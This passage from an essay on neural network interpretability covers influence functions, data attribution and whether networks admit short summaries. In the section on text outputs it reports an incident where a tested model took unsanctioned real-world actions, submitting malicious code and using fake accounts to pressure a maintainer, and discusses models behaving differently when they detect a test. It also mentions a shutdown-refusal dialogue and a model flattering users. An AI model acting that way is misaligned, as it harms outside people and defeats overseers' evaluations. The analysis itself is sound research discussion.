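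Simon and colleagues largely accept this limit. They propose that learning mechanics should be the physics of networks, research on circuits and features the biology, and the study of the model's personality and goals a psychology above both. Learning mechanics alone would be too low-level to deal with meaning. It could help researchers who study circuits and features by defining what a "feature" is and working out when their assumptions hold, such as the assumption that a behaviour is confined to a few components. Those researchers would in turn supply findings for learning mechanics to explain.

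### Removing one case

Another way to connect training with a single answer is to ask which training examples were responsible for it. Statisticians had a summary for this long before large networks existed. In 1977 R. Dennis Cook proposed a measure of how far a regression moves when an analyst removes one case. Cook's distance for case i is

Dᵢ = sum over all cases of (prediction − prediction without case i)² / (p s²)

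where p is the number of coefficients, including the constant, and s² is the estimated variance of the errors. The analyst doesn't have to refit the model for every case, because the same number equals

Dᵢ = e² h / (p s² (1 − h)²)

Here e is the case's error in the original fit. The leverage h runs from 0 to 1 and measures how unusual the case's inputs are.

Five invented cases show why the error alone is not enough. Least squares gives them a line with a slope of 0.28.

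| x | y | Error | Leverage | Cook's distance | Slope without this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.96 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.24 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 4 | −0.48 | 0.92 | 17.25 | 1.00 |

The last case has a modest error because it has pulled the line towards itself. Without it, the line would pass exactly through the other four. A large Cook's distance means that the conclusions depend heavily on a case, not that the case is wrong.

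Nobody can retrain a large network once for every training example, and networks have no exact shortcut like Cook's. Influence functions, which Frank Hampel developed in robust statistics in 1974 and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect instead. They ask what would happen if one example counted very slightly more. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the formula as

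influence of example z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here f is the quantity the researcher wants to explain, such as the log probability of an answer, and θ is the full set of parameters. The rightmost term, ∇L(z, θ), lists how the loss on example z changes with each parameter. H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the parameters. ∇f(θ) then converts the resulting shift in the parameters into a change in f. Dividing by the number of training examples gives the estimated effect of adding another copy of z, and reversing the sign gives the effect of removing it.

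For the line above, with the slope as f, the formula estimates that removing the last case would raise the slope from 0.28 to 0.34, but the slope actually rises to 1.00. The estimate leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − h), which is 12.5 for that case. In a linear regression, the average leverage equals the number of coefficients divided by the number of cases, so the error affects most cases when a model has nearly as many parameters as data points. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) confirms that influence functions are comparatively inaccurate for such models and proposes a rescaled version that is more accurate.

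### Approximations for large networks

The formula assumes that training ended at a unique minimum of the loss. Networks have many equally good parameter settings, so H may have no inverse, and engineers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. Researchers therefore replace H with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant λ (unrelated to the learning coefficient) to its diagonal so that it always has an inverse.

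*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that, with this replacement, the formula approximates the effect of pushing the finished network to fit one example better or worse, with penalties for changing its other predictions and for moving its parameters far. This is a more local change than retraining without the example, so the formula would miss any case where the example had sent training down a different path.

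The matrix is also enormous. Grosse and colleagues, working with Anthropic, applied the method to a language model with 52 billion parameters, whose matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Their approximation, called EK-FAC, treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to about two million, plus a correction for each weight.

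Grosse and colleagues used as one query a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the dialogue, and one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. In the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal seems lonely and its crew is about to leave. This suggests imitation of stories more than a plan to survive. But the researchers could search only a fraction of the training text, and they analysed the model before it was trained to be an assistant.

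### Do the estimates match retraining?

A plausible passage is weak evidence that the estimate is right. Removing examples and retraining checks the estimate directly, but it takes many runs because two runs on the same data differ by chance. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test on GPT-2 that took 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples on its own.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removed the chance differences between training runs by fixing the model's starting weights and the order of the data. It calculated the exact derivative of the final output with respect to the weight given to each training example, by working backwards through every step of training. When a random 1% of the images used to train a small image classifier were dropped, its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the true losses after retraining, compared with 0.25 for existing methods.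 For a language model with two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing.

So influence itself can be a good summary, and much of the earlier failure came from the approximations. The exact method takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for each output explained. Its accuracy falls as more data is removed. It also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and standard procedures often do not.

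Methods that need less computation still have trouble finding the source of a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model fictitious facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. When each fact was in only one document, EK-FAC found the right document 70% of the time. When each fact was in 50 documents, EK-FAC found 45% of them. Another popular method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%.

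They traced much of the failure to the loss. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of −log p is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log odds. A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore contributes a hundredth of the gradient it would under log odds, even if it is the word that states the fact. Switching to log odds and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

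If 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting any one of them would probably change little, so a low influence score for each can be correct. But the benchmark rewards finding documents that state the fact, whether or not they made a difference to the model, and a plain keyword search did well on it.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without all the sentences that showed a particular pattern. For outputs that depended on the pattern, they then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences contained it. For one grammatical pattern, the choice of quantifier after "there are", up to 86% did. The figure was 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts.

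Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. For facts learned from Wikipedia, such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Removing the supporting sentences from the training data reduced the model's accuracy on such facts by only about three percentage points, from 20.5%. The model can partly guess a fact from scattered evidence, so a fact may not have a source the way a quotation does.

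### The recipe as the description

Lillicrap and Kording concluded that the best available description of a network is the recipe for training it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students understand that code, and engineers can change it to solve new problems. The trained weights are of little use beyond the task they already perform.

The successes of scaling laws and the edge of stability support this argument, because both relate a network's behaviour to its recipe. Scaling laws relate the loss to the size of the network and the amount of data, and the edge of stability relates the sharpness to the step size. Influence functions also relate behaviour to the recipe, but they use the training data, which is the part of the recipe that isn't short.

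The recipe also leaves part of the outcome to chance. Breiman's small networks were trained with the same recipe on the same data but reached many different solutions. Someone who knew Chinchilla's size and how much data it was trained on could predict its loss to within a few per cent. To learn its answer to a question, they would have to train the model and ask it, and they still would not know why it gave that answer.

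Lillicrap and Kording left open the possibility of something better, an intermediate language for describing how trained networks work. Their test is demanding, since engineers should be able to use the language to write a powerful network without any training. GPT-6 Astra's handwritten network for Breakout comes close to meeting it, but only for a very simple task.

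## Is neural network opacity a missing-summary problem?

Nobody has yet found the intermediate language that Lillicrap and Kording hoped for, or a set of quantities that does for neural networks what coefficients and odds ratios do for regression. Perhaps the subject is just young. On this view, the missing-summary thesis, networks are opaque today as equations with several inputs were in 1900, and they will become legible once somebody invents the right summaries and works out what they mean.

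### The case for waiting

Legendre published least squares in 1805, and Yule gave the first general account of what a coefficient measures in 1907. In between, very able people, including Pearson, calculated coefficients correctly but misinterpreted them. A sceptic at the time could reasonably have concluded that such equations predict well but have no parts that can be interpreted.

People who study networks also have far better access to their subject than Yule had to his. Yule could not rerun the 1870s with stricter Poor Law unions, whereas network researchers can measure and change anything inside a network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares them to a physicist who could see subatomic particles with the naked eye and move each atom at will.

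In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) take it as an axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical ones only in size. Both are functions with parameters fitted to measurements, and classical models can be hard to follow too. Some predictions in particle physics depend on nearly impossible integrals, yet physicists can still pick out parts of their behaviour and relate them to the theory. The paper makes an exception for models so large that they are physical systems in their own right, and large language models are the obvious candidates.

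Linear models are not always readable either. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three things people mean when they call a model transparent: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, each part has an intuitive meaning, or the training procedure is well understood. Linear models reliably have only the last of these. A linear model that predicts whether a film review is favourable might have 50,000 coefficients, one for each word in the dictionary. Nobody can take in that many, and a compact neural network might be easier to follow. Linear models also often need heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy, and their coefficients then lose their intuitive meaning. Yule's London equation was readable partly because it had only four numbers.

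The century between Legendre and Yule makes this case look stronger than it is, though it is still a good one. Astronomers did not need a general theory of coefficients, because they already knew from physics what theirs meant. Interpreting coefficients became a serious problem when Pearson gave several inputs separate coefficients in 1896, and Yule solved it eleven years later. People have been proposing summaries of neural networks for much longer than that, since at least 1991. Yule also only had to find out what his numbers measured, because everyone agreed on how to calculate them, while neural network researchers still disagree about which numbers to calculate.

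### Inputs that come with names

A coefficient is readable partly because somebody named and measured the inputs before fitting the model. A teacher could not interpret the 0.77 in the line for the Portuguese pupils if the input were called h₃₁₇ and had no units. The quantities inside a network have arbitrary labels like this and no units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network's features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to propose before they could look for them. Gambhir and colleagues likewise separate working out a model's structure from connecting it to scientific knowledge. A physicist can see what a layer of an image network responds to and still be unable to relate it to anything physical.

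The best reply is that names give less understanding than they seem to. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, uses a textbook causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which makes the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics would be the same if random strings replaced the words that make the diagram look clear, or if the diagram instead showed the season affecting bedroom temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's work. Wentworth argues that checking whether a variable called "tree" tracks trees is the same problem as checking what a neuron tracks.

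A commenter on the post objected that the number of quantities still matters. A model with five unlabelled quantities is easier to work out than one with 5,000, but if one model has a trillion and another a quadrillion, neither is readable.

A label in a regression usually records how somebody made a measurement, even though Wentworth is right that the mathematics ignores it. Yule's "out-relief ratio", for example, came from officials' counts of people inside and outside workhouses. A network's inputs are also backed by measurements, but its hidden units aren't. Wentworth's warning applies better to labels that go beyond what was measured, as when Yule used population growth to stand for economic conditions.

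In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for the concepts that machines use. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" whose activity rose and fell with how favourable a text was. Readers may assume from the name that the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that what it tracks probably differs from that in ways nobody has worked out.

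The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world titles. But the researchers had looked for concepts that were teachable, so the result doesn't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

Hewitt and colleagues also tried adding words to Gemma, a Google language model. They kept the model fixed and trained only the list of numbers that represents each new word, using pairs of better and worse answers to prompts that contained it. One word was meant to make answers more varied. Without it, the model nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a secret number from 1 to 9, and even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses have a 69% chance.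 With the new word in the prompt, the guesses became much more varied.

That experiment taught a human idea to a machine. Only one of the words was meant to convey a machine's idea to people, and it stood for the quality of an answer as Gemma itself scores it. When asked for an answer that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma produced text that it later scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when asked for one that was "extremely not" good. So the word does capture some of the model's preference. But people learned about that preference, for example that refusals score badly, by reading the answers and scores rather than from the word itself.

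The odds ratio was likewise of little use to doctors until Cornfield connected it to risk. Naming a quantity makes it easier to discuss, but somebody still has to find out what question people can use it to answer.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap in concepts to widen as models improve, because machines that outperform people will rely on ideas that people have never needed. Others expect the gap to close by itself. On present evidence, the lack of names for these ideas will probably delay efforts to make the models legible, possibly for a long time. Census officials had already named the categories Yule used, but researchers have to name these concepts themselves, and the chess project suggests that they sometimes can.

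### Summaries that leave things out

The parameters of a linear model also summarise it perfectly. With thirty yes/no inputs, 31 numbers give its output in all 1,073,741,824 possible cases. This is possible because statisticians chose a form that allows it, not because of anything they discovered about the data. A function with no restriction on its form would need a separate number for every case. Much of the accuracy of neural networks comes from their far less restricted form, so any short summary of a network has to discard most of the function it computes.

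Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations "must be wrong," where an explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If it matched the original completely, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about the original in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which.

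An imitation can also match a model's predictions while computing them differently. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that the score seems to be nonlinear in age and might not use race. Race could get a coefficient in the linear model merely because it is correlated with variables whose effects a straight line describes badly.

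Her advice is to fit readable models in the first place. She gives one for the same task, which an algorithm found in data from a county in Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

and no arrest for everyone else. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, and the errors are independent, 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

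Rudin also gives a reason to expect that such models often exist. When many models fit the data with nearly the same accuracy, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect, at least one of them is likely to be simple. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more than switching algorithms, because it exposed errors in the data.

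This is persuasive for decisions based on tables of meaningful inputs, but much less so for language and images. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can hold a conversation. Her example from image recognition adds a final layer to a network that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from the training images, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. A user can see which parts the network matched, but an ordinary network still computes the resemblance.

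The best reply to Rudin is that a summary does not have to replace the model. An average income can be correct even though it cannot reproduce anybody's income. Likewise, partial dependence gives an input's average effect on the predictions exactly, even though it leaves out the interactions. Rudin herself suggests calling many so-called explanations "summary statistics of predictions", and she objects when people present them as accounts of how a model works.

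The loss of detail limits the comparison, because no short list of numbers will describe a large network as fully as a slope and an intercept describe a line. But people can still get an exact answer to one question at a time if they specify the question.

### Explanations that are not unique

Fitting an equation to a dataset by least squares gives only one possible set of coefficients, unless one input is an exact combination of the others. But Méloux and colleagues showed that when people look for the circuit behind a network's behaviour, they can find different circuits that pass the same tests.

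But coefficients are unique only after somebody has chosen the inputs. Lipton mentions that the coefficient linking vaccination to flu can be positive or negative, depending on whether the equation also includes signs of vulnerability such as old age. In an invented example, half the population is frail, and doctors have vaccinated most of the frail people and few of the others.

| | Share vaccinated | Flu risk if unvaccinated | Flu risk if vaccinated |
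|---|---|---|---|
| Frail half | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| Healthy half | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Everyone | 50% | 5.6% | 9.2% |

The coefficient on vaccination is +3.6 percentage points when vaccination is the only input and −6 when frailty is added. Each is the unique solution to its own equation, but a reader who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the vaccine. Statisticians deal with this by stating which inputs they used.

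Researchers could treat networks similarly, by stating which explanations they considered and how they measured the errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that every network's internal computations determine a single ideal explanation of it. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer and its final answers match the network's output. This test is stricter than the one most circuits have to pass, but several explanations may still pass it, because the same activations can fit more than one logical reading of a circuit.

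Ayonrinde and Jaburi also quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". They add that someone has to choose how to measure the precision. The right scale and measure depend on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to make a model slightly more polite can accept a rougher explanation than one who has to guarantee that the model will never reveal a password.

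The two flu coefficients, however, differ because they come from different equations, and knowing who tends to get vaccinated settles which one to use. The rival circuits are explanations of one fixed network whose numbers are all known, so more data about the world would not help choose between them. Further experiments on the network can rule out some of the circuits, but nobody knows in general which experiments will do it.

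This also limits the comparison, mostly for claims about mechanism. A researcher should not expect to find *the* circuit for a behaviour unless the tests can rule out other candidate circuits. Quantities that depend only on inputs and outputs are not affected.

### Text instead of a number

The outcome of Yule's equation was a percentage, whereas a language model produces text, which can't be averaged. The network itself does produce numbers, a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, perhaps thousands of times. It may also let the model search the web or run programs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the model from this larger system and warn that an explanation of one may not explain the other.

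Open-ended output on its own only delays summary, because text can be summarised once somebody decides how to score it, for example by whether an answer is a refusal or whether a program works. The score turns the model into a function with a numerical output, so the usual averages and margins of error apply. Choosing a score takes judgement, as did deciding who counted as a pauper.

A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. An incident in July 2026 shows how this affects a summary. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned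 actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs are independent. That is a good summary quantity for this task under these conditions, but applying it to other tasks or conditions is problematic.

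Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the task in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. So asking a model how it would act is a poor substitute for measuring its behaviour. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

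Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason, which could be improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated.

Let t be 1 if a situation looks like a test to the model and 0 if it doesn't. If every evaluation has t = 1 and most real use has t = 0, a model that attacks in 2% of cases everywhere and a model that attacks in 2% of tests and 20% of real cases will produce the same evaluation results. The effect of t is not identifiable from these evaluations, for the same reason that nobody could separate the effects of x₁ and x₂ when every case was (0,0) or (1,1). More tests of the same kind would only narrow the margin of error around the 2%.

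Regression has a milder version of this problem. Lipton notes that FICO, whose credit scores many American lenders use, trains its models with logistic regression, partly for interpretability. Borrowers who know what goes into the score can improve it without becoming more able to repay, for instance by asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same amount. The coefficients then describe a relationship that no longer holds. Here the borrowers change their behavior and the formula stays the same, whereas a language model's fitted function itself responds to signs of being watched.

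Test detection therefore limits the comparison more seriously than the need to score text does. It doesn't invalidate the comparison, because researchers can try to vary t by making evaluations harder to recognise or by sampling what the model does in ordinary use. They could also look for a signal of test detection in the activations. Until they have done so, they should report a summary from evaluations with the population it describes, as they should for any other summary.

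### Systems that may have no short account

The most radical objection is that a neural network may have no short summary to find. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) makes this argument about attempts to explain networks through their neurons and circuits. It classes modern AI models with the weather and the brain as complex systems, in which enormous numbers of parts affect one another weakly and nonlinearly. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists do not add up the contribution of every neuron.

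Their central argument is that a description short enough for people to hold in mind probably can't capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such a description takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. If a kilobyte were enough, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model. A description that kept only the general patterns would be shorter, but it would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

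They add that the record so far is poor. A 2023 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla took months to find the components involved in a single task, and those components did less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind's researchers said they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, partly because the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

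Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. He also lists cases in which studying a network's insides led to a better one, going back to a 2013 method that helped its inventors find a record-breaking image classifier. On safety, he concedes that when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it through training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. He says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

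Potts's comparison with biology is better evidence that the work is worth doing than that the answer will be short. Biologists have learned an enormous amount about the cell, but they haven't been able to fit it on one page. People designed the training procedure, but not the solution it finds. Potts's allies Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree with him on this point, writing that networks "aren't built; they're grown".

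Their own reply starts from the fact that networks generalise to cases outside their training data. A network can do this only if it has learned regularities in the data, and a regularity allows a shorter description. For example, an equation and a starting point are enough to record the positions of an ideal pendulum. A network that had memorised random answers would contain no such regularities. So wherever a network generalises, there is some structure to find.

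That seems right, but the description could still be long. A model with terabytes of weights may already be a compressed account of a much larger body of text. Finding the structure could give a description a thousand times smaller than the weights, and that would still be gigabytes.

People might also lack the concepts to follow the description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define "alien concepts" as ideas that matter to a network's behaviour but that no amount of teaching could convey to a human. Their principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that few or no such concepts exist. The strong version holds that people can understand everything important about how the network behaves, and the weak version that they can understand most of it. Both versions refer to an "explanatory complexity class" that nobody has yet defined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, and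 they accept that if even the weak version is false, the search for mechanisms faces obstacles it cannot overcome.

Even a proof of the strong version might not rescue the missing-summary thesis. The conjecture is inspired by the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, and it similarly allows people unlimited time, notes and tools. Under those conditions, a person could understand a language model by working through its arithmetic, whereas coefficients became useful because a busy official could read four of them in a minute. The weak version covers only "most" behaviour, which could leave out exactly the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

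Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about length is strongest against a summary meant to reproduce the whole model. It is much weaker against a summary used to answer one question, such as a scaling law that predicts a model's average loss from two numbers. They do not object to summaries of that sort. They recommend starting from higher-level patterns, and they favour representation engineering. This method looks for directions in the activations of many neurons at once that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. This is a search for better summaries at a different level, much like the one the physicists of learning mechanics propose.

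If the complexity objection is correct, one form of the comparison fails, because nobody will ever write down how a large network works as briefly as Yule wrote down his equation. Nobody has proved the objection, but what is known about these models makes a page-long description of the mechanism look unlikely, even given more time. A description running to gigabytes might still be useful to other AI models, which can already read the weights of some very small networks, but people would need a summary of it.
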